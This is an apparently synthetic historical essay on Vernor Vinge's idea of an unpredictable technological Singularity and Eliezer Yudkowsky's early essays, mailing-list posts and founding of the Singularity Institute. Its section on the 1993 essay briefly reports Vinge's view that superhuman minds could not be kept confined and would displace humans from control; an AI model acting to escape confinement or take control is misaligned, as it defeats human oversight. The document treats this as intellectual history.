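# Vernor Vinge's unpredictable Singularity and Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing, 1996 to 2000

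## The two writers and the texts in question

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science-fiction writer who held that people cannot foresee what happens once greater-than-human minds exist. He called the arrival of such minds the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979), an American writer on artificial intelligence, took up the idea as a teenager and built his first essays on it. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation whose stated purpose was to create a self-improving AI. Readers can largely determine from dated documents how much of Vinge's claim Yudkowsky kept and how much he changed, because he published on the early web and argued his case on a mailing list whose old posts are still online.

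### The mathematician and the teenager

Vinge taught at San Diego State University until 2000 and also wrote fiction. His first published story, "Apartness", came out in 1965, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). His second, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about a brain wired directly to a computer's data, so his interest in enhanced minds long predates his use of the word "Singularity". He became widely known through the novella "True Names" (1981). *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79* (Sandomir, 2024) describes it as an early glimpse of cyberspace.

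Vinge introduced the Singularity in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list he kept on his university web page, he calls the piece "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". His fullest statement came ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He had already put such minds, called Powers, into his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The book shared the Hugo Award, the best-known prize in science fiction.

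Yudkowsky never attended college, as Scientific American noted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Issa Rice, in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979, so he was 17 when he announced two new web pages to the Extropians mailing list on 18 November 1996. The pages were "Staring into the Singularity" and "Algernon's Law", a guide to enhancing human intelligence with the technology of the day. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, recommended both to "all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)".

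The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the present limits of human lifespan, body and mind. Their list was an unusually good place to test such an idea. Max More, the philosopher who had led the movement from its early days, recalled in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part. The economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney were also regulars.

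In September 1998 Hanson tried to keep the list's discussion to Vinge's own concept of the singularity, and on 16 September he forwarded a reply from Vinge. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves the exchange, including a message from Hanson that bears on what Yudkowsky took from Vinge. In it, Hanson complained that many people preferred to talk about their own idea of a singularity. He wrote that he had been answering Yudkowsky's analysis, which rested on Yudkowsky's concept "of a few big wins", and that he supposed he should stop if the subject was to be Vinge. So less than two years after "Staring", Hanson, at least, already considered Yudkowsky's Singularity separate from Vinge's.

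### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was thinking about starting an organisation some time before he had one. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the list how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a Californian group concerned with nanotechnology, had started. He asked about their first funders, volunteers, incorporation and the text of their charters, and told readers not to take the question as a promise. A few months later, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a non-profit "Singularity Institute" in *The Plan to Singularity*. It would pay one or two full-time developers at first and grow to a couple of dozen people if it found a major sponsor.

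His co-founders were Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Sources disagree about the day the Institute was founded. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of an encyclopedia entry on the Institute, gives 22 July 2000. Rice gives 27 July and quotes the Institute's own "About" page, which is the better authority. The Institute's tax return for that year gives only the month. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the Institute was founded in Atlanta, Georgia, and Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians list, where both had been active for years.

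The Institute announced in April 2001 that it had tax-exempt status and could take donations. It took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013, according to EA Forum's *machine intelligence research institute*.

### Four terms

*The Singularity.* Vinge uses the word to mean the creation, by technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, together with its effect, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.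 He also predicted faster progress, but a world of very fast progress with no minds above the human level would not be a Singularity in his sense.

Yudkowsky kept this meaning and added another. In the *Plan*, he calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the "old definition". As a goal, he writes, the Singularity is the existence of at least one transhuman (a being of more than human ability) with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Vinge used the word for an event that people should expect, while Yudkowsky also used it for a goal that a group of people could work towards, with a condition for success.

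*Superintelligence.* The word covers any mind well above the human level. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and Vinge quotes the passage at length. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. In his early work Yudkowsky often writes "SI" for a superintelligence, or borrows "Power" from Vinge's novel.

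*Seed AI*, Yudkowsky's route to the Singularity, is an AI that starts out "dumber than human" but can redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passes the human level. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky credited it with promising results in game-playing and computer chip design. His *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* lists seed AI among the Institute's subjects of study, next to "Friendly AI", which it describes as "goal architectures for benevolence".

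Vinge proposed the name *intelligence amplification*, or IA, for reaching superhuman intelligence by improving people or joining them closely to computers. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of one human and one computer. He also discussed more distant possibilities, including links between nerves and silicon, and experiments that would give developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

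### The texts and their dates

Nine texts carry most of the evidence.

| Date | Text | Form, and state of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| January 1983 | Vinge, "First Word" | Opinion piece in *Omni*; fixed in print |
| 1987 | Vinge, *True Names and Other Dangers* | Story collection with a foreword by Vinge; fixed in print |
| April 1992 | Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Novel; fixed in print |
| 30–31 March 1993 | Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Symposium paper; a slightly changed version in *Whole Earth Review*, Winter 1993 |
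| 18 November 1996 | Yudkowsky, "Staring into the Singularity" | Web essay; the circulated copy is version 1.2.5, May 2001 |
| 1998 | Yudkowsky, "Coding a Transhuman AI" | Technical web document; version 2.0a in May 2000, version 2.2.0 in September 2000 |
| 1998 | Yudkowsky, "Singularity Analysis" | Web essay; copyright line of 1998 |
| September 1999 to January 2000 | Yudkowsky, "The Plan to Singularity" | Web document; version 1.0 on 1 January 2000, version 1.0.10 in April 2001 |
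| April to June 2001 | Yudkowsky, "Creating Friendly AI" | Book-length web document; version 0.9 on 18 April, version 1.0 on 15 June |

The two texts of 1998 both grew out of the Singularity Colloquium, a written exchange on Vinge's idea to which Vinge, More, Hanson and Bostrom all contributed. More said there that he expected human-level AI but doubted that it would immediately lead to something drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, considered this the best objection anyone had raised. He began listing the properties of a seed AI that would settle the question, then realised that the list needed its own page, which became "Coding a Transhuman AI". "Creating Friendly AI" falls just outside the period and is useful mainly for seeing where the earlier work was heading.

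### Pages that changed after publication

Yudkowsky's web pages are harder to date than the table suggests, because he kept revising them under the same titles. *The Plan to Singularity* is the clearest example. It proposes founding an institute, but according to a note near the top of the April 2001 copy, the institute already exists and its creation has made much of the document obsolete. The open-source project and AI industry described at length later in the document are also no longer the strategy, according to the note. Some older ideas appear only in passing. Yudkowsky mentions that running the final program across the whole Internet was "formerly a major part" of his vision, and that he has abandoned the idea for fear of public or government opposition. Quoting this copy as the *Plan* of 1999 will therefore introduce some errors.

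"Staring into the Singularity" has the same problem, which matters more here because people cite this essay for what Yudkowsky believed at 17. The commonly circulated copy is Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May 2001, four and a half years after the announcement. In the comments on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, someone asked how an essay from 1996 could mention an institute founded in 2000. The earliest copy a commenter there could find dated from 2000, after the institute was founded, and already linked to its website.

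Yudkowsky may have changed little besides the links, but there is some reason to suspect he changed more. By September 1998, he was telling the Extropians in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he had published the essay and "got large chunks of it wrong". That gave him a motive to revise the page, which he could edit at any time. Without an archived copy from 1996 or 1997, nobody can say which chunks he meant or whether he fixed them.

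The announcement of 18 November 1996 is reliable evidence because the list's archive preserved it as a dated message. Though short, it shows that the essay already tried to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and treated talk about life after the Singularity as futile. The essay also contained what Yudkowsky called the Interim Meaning of Life, a rule of action for the time being, which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. All three ideas were therefore in the essay by November 1996, even if the text around them changed later.

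Other posts help in the same way. When Yudkowsky set up a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, he pasted the text of the relevant web page into his message to the Extropians, so *LIST* preserves its wording even if he later changed the page. A sentence that appears only in version 1.2.5 of "Staring" is good evidence of what Yudkowsky was willing to publish in May 2001. It may date from 1996, but confirming that requires a dated post or an early capture of the page.

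"Coding a Transhuman AI" needs similar care, because references to it from 1998 and from late 2000 are to different documents. "Singularity Analysis" cites the first version, which Yudkowsky describes there as a "200K-tome". He rushed out version 2.0a in May 2000, in time for a Foresight Institute gathering, and in the *Plan* he credits the second version with the better understanding of seed AI that led him to change his strategy.

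Vinge's writings pose far fewer problems because most of them appeared in print, but the 1993 essay circulates in two versions. In the symposium text, Vinge writes "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change". The copy headed *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY* (1993) omits "I argue in this paper that", so he asserts the claim directly. The openings also differ elsewhere in phrasing, but in both, Vinge gives the same cause for the change, the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

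## Vinge's claim that the future beyond greater minds cannot be foreseen

Vinge encountered the problem as a fiction writer well before he made the argument in an essay. The hero of his story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to human level. Vinge never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment. He did once try something similar, but John Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected it. In a passage from *True Names and Other Dangers*, reproduced in the web entry *Vinge law*, Vinge recalls how Campbell's letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

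Vinge concluded from this that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile. He also took the failure as evidence about the future. He had only extended a technology in a straight line, and this had led to what he called an abyss. He wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but no dog ever could. By implication, even the best writers are like the dog when they try to foresee what follows the arrival of minds greater than their own.

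### The wall that science-fiction writers met

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a *Locus* interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In the *Omni* piece, published in January 1983 and about 900 words long, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", beyond which people would no longer understand the world. He drew out the consequences for fiction, arguing that no writer could realistically extrapolate as far as an interstellar civilisation, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

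In the 1987 collection Vinge reused much of this wording but changed the image, describing the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". This is a weaker claim, because people can sometimes replace a failed model with a better one, whereas nobody outside a black hole can see into its centre. But Vinge kept both ideas, adding in the same sentence that the world will pass beyond our understanding. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) traced the word to both mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and physics, where it is a place where the rules profoundly change. He added that nothing need become infinite.

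By 1993 Vinge was saying that many science-fiction writers shared the difficulty. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future", he wrote. They had once been able to set such fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires, and not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to a post-human age.

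The wall that science-fiction writers face is only suggestive evidence about the future. A novelist has to put a character's thoughts on the page, and may be unable to do this for a greater mind even if an engineer or an economist could estimate that mind's broad effects. On the other hand, science-fiction writers have strong reasons to find a way through the wall, and they mostly found ways around it. In comments he wrote in 2003 for a reprint of the essay, Vinge says that they have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible, or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

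### The argument step by step

Vinge never set out his argument in numbered steps, but the 1993 essay contains all of these:

1. People will probably create minds greater than their own, and soon.
2. Those minds will then drive events.
3. People cannot model what such minds will do.
4. Forecasts therefore fail beyond that point.

Vinge has most to say about the likelihood of greater minds. He lists four ways they might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Having several routes made him more confident, presumably because one could fail and leave the others open. But all four depend on better computer hardware, so they would all be set back if hardware stopped improving. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three depended largely on it, and in his 2003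 comments he decided that the biological route did too, indirectly.

He took that possibility seriously. At a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, Vinge wrote, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and there might never be a Singularity.

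By 2003 he considered software the stronger objection, and he offered a half-joking law called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Under this law, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, H, so E = k log H. Each doubling of H adds a fixed amount, k log 2, to E. If hardware kept doubling at regular intervals, the limit on software's effectiveness would therefore rise only linearly.

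Vinge also accepted that events could prove him wrong. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked him where he would go with a round-trip ticket through time. Vinge chose fifty years into the future. He expected that by then the Singularity would have happened, or people would probably know in detail why it could not.

Vinge's conclusion also depends on his assumption that greater minds would drive events, though this step gets less attention. If they left human affairs alone, people could go on forecasting harvests and elections much as before. Vinge writes that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. In a statement that appears in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he says that the human race will leave centre stage and that other intelligences will drive the world. He supports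 this partly with the economic argument that every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, and partly with his belief that nobody could keep such minds confined.

The claim that people cannot model greater minds matters most, and Vinge gives the least argument for it. When he asks what happens a month or two after the Singularity, he admits, "I have only analogies to point to", and offers the rise of humankind. The comparison with animals shows that a gap between two kinds of mind can be wide enough to prevent understanding, but not that the next gap will be that wide. Finney (1998) questioned the comparison on the Extropians list by asking how bad insects really are at predicting people.

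Vinge comes closer to giving a reason at the end of the essay, where he describes what greater minds might be like. They could communicate much faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He argues that ordinary ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they are based on isolated, unchanging minds that exchange little information. The same argument could be extended to economics or politics, which also treat persons as fixed units.

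This argument is better than the analogy, but it supports the narrower conclusion that certain familiar concepts would fail. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "unknowable", because Vinge has just described these minds in some detail. He then says he thinks some notions of ethics would still apply among them.

*Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 post to the Extropians list, distinguishes between predicting the future and imagining what it could contain. People in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, yet Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival. Forecasters are usually wrong because they pick the wrong possibility. Vinge's worry, on this reading, is that people will be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. That fits the example of Twain and the dog, since Twain could conceive of television without knowing how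 or when anyone would build it.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge introduces his two grades of superhuman mind while explaining why he thinks confinement would fail. His example of weak superhumanity is a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. At that ratio, the prisoner gets about 19,000 years of thought in one week of the jailers' time.

Vinge guesses that a mind of this kind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He does not say why, but a later passage suggests a reason. He writes that after a few thousand years, a mind that stays at the same capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. Running a million times faster than the outside world, the confined mind would reach that point in a day or two of outside time.

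For Vinge, making a mind of human quality run faster would not be enough to produce strong superhumanity. He finds it hard to say precisely what it would be, so he uses a comparison with a lesser mind. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight. He plainly expects the answer no. In the symposium text he adds in brackets that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He dropped this aside from the revised version, which is a pity, because in it he attributes the difference to how a mind is organised.

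The prediction horizon depends on strong superhumanity, meaning minds that are more capable than human minds and not only faster. A speeded-up human mind would still have recognisably human wants and ways of reasoning. Outsiders could not keep up with it, but a patient reader could follow any one piece of its work. A forecaster could treat it as a very large research institute working around the clock, and would get the dates badly wrong but would not face anything inconceivable.

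Vinge said much the same about uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) wrote that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity. The uploaded people would not become much greater within themselves, and even immortality would leave them within "the compass of the original blueprint". But he added that, to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would still exist. Weak superhumanity could therefore disrupt the world while leaving it understandable in principle.

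Vinge does not address a tension between the dog example and his explanation of why progress would accelerate, which relies on speed. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He says machines will run such simulations faster still, and that this will bring a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. But the dog example suggests that speed alone would not bring such a change. The two passages are consistent only if fast minds use their speed to build better minds.

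### Good's explosion and von Neumann's remark

I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

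Good describes a growth in ability, not a limit on foresight, and he even allows for a first machine docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge replied that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". An intelligence explosion and the unpredictability Vinge feared could also each occur without the other. An explosion might produce minds whose conduct people could still broadly predict, while a single strongly superhuman mind that never improved itself might be as opaque as Vinge feared.

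Vinge himself did not always distinguish superhumanity from the intellectual runaway. Early in the 1993 essay, he writes that superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity. A few pages later, discussing how the Singularity might fail to happen, he says the essence is the intellectual runaway.

Von Neumann's remark about an approaching singularity is closer to Vinge's claim than the 1993 essay suggests. In Ulam's account, published in a 1958 tribute, human affairs "as we know them, could not continue" beyond that point. In the *Locus* interview, Vinge took this to mean that technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, and he agreed that this much was like his own view. But he gave a different cause, which was that the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

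A world could therefore reach von Neumann's singularity without reaching Vinge's, or the reverse. If research on greater minds stalled while human engineers kept transforming everything else very rapidly, that would be von Neumann's singularity, but Vinge would consider it only a glut of riches. People would still reach Vinge's horizon if strongly superhuman minds emerged gradually over a century, even though progress might never seem explosive to anyone alive at the time.

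Readers were confusing Vinge's idea with von Neumann's by 1989. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a story by Marc Stiegler, published in *Analog* that April, in which a character credits the Singularity to "Vernor and Vinge". The character says it will come when change is so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, which is von Neumann's idea.

### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

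Vinge put the claim most strongly in the interview with Kelly, where he said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet in the same interview he suggested that the Singularity might explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other intelligent life, because other civilisations perhaps become so weird that there is no way to interact with them. If "completely unknowable" were literally true, he would have no grounds for this conjecture about how greater minds behave.

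Hanson (1998) complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, on 7 September, Hanson (1998) reported that Vinge's answers had "mostly satisfied" him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He found little to object to in the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable", and now disagreed about speed. In his view, most thoughtful people would grant that humanity's descendants might become very hard to envision over a billion years. But Vinge expected superhuman AI within a few decades and a comparable transformation within a few years after that.

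Hanson took the argument for this prediction to be that progress speeds up when the processors involved do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might matter only above some threshold and could still be too weak to contribute much. He may be right, but the record so far would still not support the prediction. The dispute also has little bearing on whether the future beyond greater minds can be foreseen, since a mind that arrived late or slowly could be just as hard to understand.

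On 16 September, Hanson forwarded Vinge's own restatement of his position to the list. Vinge had reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence is "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

This is milder than the argument of 1993. "Plausible" has replaced a firm belief that greater minds would come within thirty years. The step about driving events is no longer stated. "Less understandable" is a comparison, which allows people to understand a fair amount. Vinge mostly kept to comparisons afterwards. In his 2005 slides, he described what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", and he told Strange Horizons, a magazine of speculative fiction, that an alien civilisation past its singularity would be "significantly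 more unintelligible" than one that had yet to reach it.

### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's complaint

In the same message, Vinge defended his habit of speculating about a future he had called unknowable. He wrote that his two points did not specify or restrict what the post-human world would be like. He enjoyed guessing about it, usually after admitting that he "shouldn't have any business doing so". His guesses conflicted with one another, but he considered them relevant as long as they arose from the original point.

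For planning purposes, Vinge sorted the possibilities into three groups: no Singularity (or none that anybody can recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. Later, in 2003, he described a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control in a few hundred hours, and a soft one as taking decades or perhaps more than a century. In 2005 he suggested that a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

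He then ranked particular scenarios, while calling it "really foolish" to bet. As of 15 September 1998, his order from most to least likely was:

1. a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", apparently meaning that intelligence emerges from great numbers of small networked processors;
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
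3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", a gentle takeoff whose name comes from a book by Gregory Stock about humanity and its machines as a single organism.

Vinge's fifth entry was a row of dots. His list does not explicitly include a deliberate project to build an AI, the route Yudkowsky favoured, though elsewhere in the message Vinge gives AI a high possibility of a hard takeoff.

Ranking scenarios need not contradict the prediction horizon. Every item on the list is about how greater minds might arrive or fail to arrive, which people can study beforehand, and none is about what such minds would do a year later. Vinge could consistently hold that people should plan for the arrival of greater minds and that their forecasts would fail soon after it. His guess about silent alien civilisations is harder to reconcile with the horizon.

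Hanson (1998) gave up about half an hour after forwarding the message, writing "O.K. Uncle" in *Singularity: Vinge responds*. He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a discussion, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen, and how fast the changes would then come, were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. He compared Vinge to Eric Drexler, who had written extensively about nanotechnology but, to Hanson's knowledge, had never publicly defended his private views on how soon it would arrive.

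Hanson had a point. The restatement does not specify how much less understandable progress would become or which kinds of forecast must fail, so almost any future with superhuman minds would fit it. But "big changes" understates what remains of Vinge's claim. Agriculture changed human life enormously, yet a farmer could have explained the basics to a hunter in an afternoon. Vinge still claims that such explanations would become harder to give. How hard a change is to explain does not depend on its size.

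The milder wording is also open to the reply that this has already happened. Damien Sullivan, whose message appears in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, had heard people say that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He argued that companies already make things too complicated for any single mind, so in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the Singularity has either already happened or is under way. Vinge had heard something similar at an AI conference in 1982, where an audience member said he figured the Metaman version had happened centuries ago.

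Vinge's last contribution went beyond the mild version of his claim. Another list member, Michael Lorrey, had proposed that the singularity was a horizon, which would recede as people became more intelligent and could see further. On 19 September Vinge agreed that this was the better word for a person who became greater than human. He still preferred "singularity" because he expected a change on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human being. He doubted that the human mind was flexible enough to absorb this change as it had absorbed earlier technical ones. "Horizon" also suggested travellers who remain themselves as they move forward, whereas he compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. He allowed that augmented participants might "take it in stride", so the barrier he had in mind applied to people who stayed as they were.

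## What Yudkowsky read, and what came from the novels

On 7 September 1998, a day after the Extropians' debate on Vinge's concept opened, Yudkowsky told the list how he had first encountered the idea. He had borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge's 1987 story collection, from the library. In the second paragraph of page 47, Vinge calls the singularity a place where extrapolation breaks down. Yudkowsky first thought, "Yes, he's right," and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published "Staring into the Singularity" a few months after reading the page, so he probably read it around the middle of 1996, when he was 16.

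He compared his experience with Vinge's. In the foreword to the collection, Vinge recalls wanting interstellar empires, supercomputers and effective immortality, and finding that such optimism had "inescapable consequences". Yudkowsky had wanted to upload himself, walk through the worlds of his favourite science fiction and fantasy, and build a planet of his own. Reading page 47 ended those hopes. He soon hoped instead that ethical superintelligences would raise him to their level, but by 1998 he was no longer sure of that.

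### Page 47

People tend to embellish such stories in hindsight, but Yudkowsky had given a plainer version much earlier. On 30 November 1996, Finney told the list that Vinge had invented the word "Singularity" in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky replied that this might be wrong, since he had first seen the word in Vinge's postscript to "Run, Bookworm, Run!" The story's correct title is "Bookworm, Run!" It is the first in the collection, and page 47 is in the note that follows it.

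The correction was no more accurate than the claim. The novel came out in 1986, a year before the collection, and Vinge had already used the word in *Omni* in 1983. But the correction is better evidence of what Yudkowsky had read than the 1998 story is, because he wrote the correction twelve days after announcing his essay and only to settle a small point.

Yudkowsky supplied more evidence the next day. Sullivan had remarked that in two of Vinge's stories set after the Singularity, "Original Sin" and "Just Peace", the people seem fairly ordinary and only their tools make no sense. Yudkowsky put this down to the rule for writing about beings smarter than oneself: "you can't. Vinge can't either." He then copied three quotations from "Staring". In one, the science-fiction writer Larry Niven says that writing a character brighter than the author is difficult but possible, because the author can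 spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in moments. In another, Yudkowsky himself complains about *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's novel about a man made more intelligent by surgery. He objects that the hero never realises that if a simple operation could do this with no drawback, natural mutation would have done it long ago.

The remaining quotation is Vinge's account of Campbell's rejection letter, from the same note as the sentence on page 47. So within two weeks of its announcement, "Staring" already quoted Vinge from the place where Yudkowsky said he had found the idea. This post is therefore also one of the few reliable sources for the essay's original text.

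Vinge believed that writers could work around Campbell's verdict, but Yudkowsky thought that even Vinge's attempts failed. On 2 December he wrote that whenever he read Vinge's conception of a smarter-than-human mind, he felt he was staring through the page into Vinge's own mind. He had the same reaction to the advanced aliens in the television series *Babylon 5*.

### What else he had to hand

The collection shows that Yudkowsky had read Vinge, acknowledged him, and used wording he could hardly have found elsewhere. These facts help show that he owed ideas to Vinge, but a resemblance between their ideas may still have other causes, and Yudkowsky himself named several other influences.

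He grew up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), Ed Regis's popular account of people working on cryonics, nanotechnology and mind uploading. He associated it with the hopes he lost when he read page 47. The book can explain his early interest in uploading and immortality, but he did not credit it for his belief that forecasting becomes impossible once greater minds exist.

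*Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on minds, mathematics and self-reference, is a more serious rival to the novels as an influence on Yudkowsky. When other list members accused Yudkowsky of Singularity-worship in December 1996, he answered that his views came from experience. He was still finding points he had missed in Hofstadter years after first reading him, and he concluded that the work of a merely smarter human is "almost impossible to comprehend". He had learned from designing software that being smarter in some area makes progress there much faster, and he concluded from his work on "Algernon's Law" that the same was true of enhancing intelligence. He wrote that a Singularity would therefore happen.

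This is consistent with the story about page 47, since someone can find an idea in one book and a reason to believe it in another. Yudkowsky also had a motive for stressing different things each time. In 1996 he was answering people who found the idea cultish, so he needed grounds that did not depend on a science-fiction writer. In 1998 the list was discussing Vinge, so saying that Vinge had converted him made a better opening.

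Part of his early case was arithmetic that he could have done without Vinge. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, shared with the list a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. It contained a six-line introduction to the Singularity, with no mention of Vinge. Computers double in power every eighteen months, he wrote, and when computers do the research, those months are months of the computers' own time. Each doubling therefore takes half as long by the clock as the one before:

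18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

By this calculation, computing power becomes infinite three years after computers match human researchers. To estimate the date, he put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and computers at 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes nearly 17 doublings, or about 25 years, and adding the last three years gives roughly 2025. He told his correspondent that the arguments were "actually totally implausible", too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

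In September 1997 Yudkowsky wrote that, before him, the standard calculation stopped at the year when AI would equal human intelligence, and people called that the Singularity. He claimed credit for continuing the calculation to infinite speed and calling that point the Singularity instead. In the same post he said that Vinge found the prospect frightening, while he himself found it "warm and cozy", and he suggested this was because he had used a computer since he was about seven.

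Yudkowsky later played down the infinity, saying in a letter published in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000 that he and others had only "half-seriously speculated" about it. He complained that people now used "Singularity" for any graph that shot up to infinity, including one of world population that did so in 2029. He insisted on Vinge's original meaning and quoted page 47 at length to prove it, though he had contributed to the confusion himself.

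### The 1993 essay

Yudkowsky did not mention "The Coming Technological Singularity", now Vinge's best-known statement of the idea, in his announcement of "Staring" or in the posts in which he defended the idea over the next two weeks. He could still have first met the idea there, since Vinge allowed anyone to copy and distribute the essay and the NASA technical reports server carried it.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have had Vinge's 1993 essay in mind in March 2000 either. In his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he credited Vinge with being the first to use "Singularity" to discuss the future, but the essay quotes von Neumann's earlier use of the word. To illustrate how enhanced minds become better at enhancing minds, Yudkowsky cited the opening pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, which is also in the essay, would have been a better illustration.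 On a later web page, Yudkowsky credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and dismissed everything he himself had written up to 2002 as "completely obsolete".

Yudkowsky may nevertheless have read the essay. By 1998 he was writing a long response to a colloquium on Vinge's concept, and it would have been odd not to look at Vinge's fullest account of it. But that was nearly two years after "Staring". The evidence supports the view that he drew on one page of a story collection in 1996, but it is a guess that he had also drawn on the essay by then.

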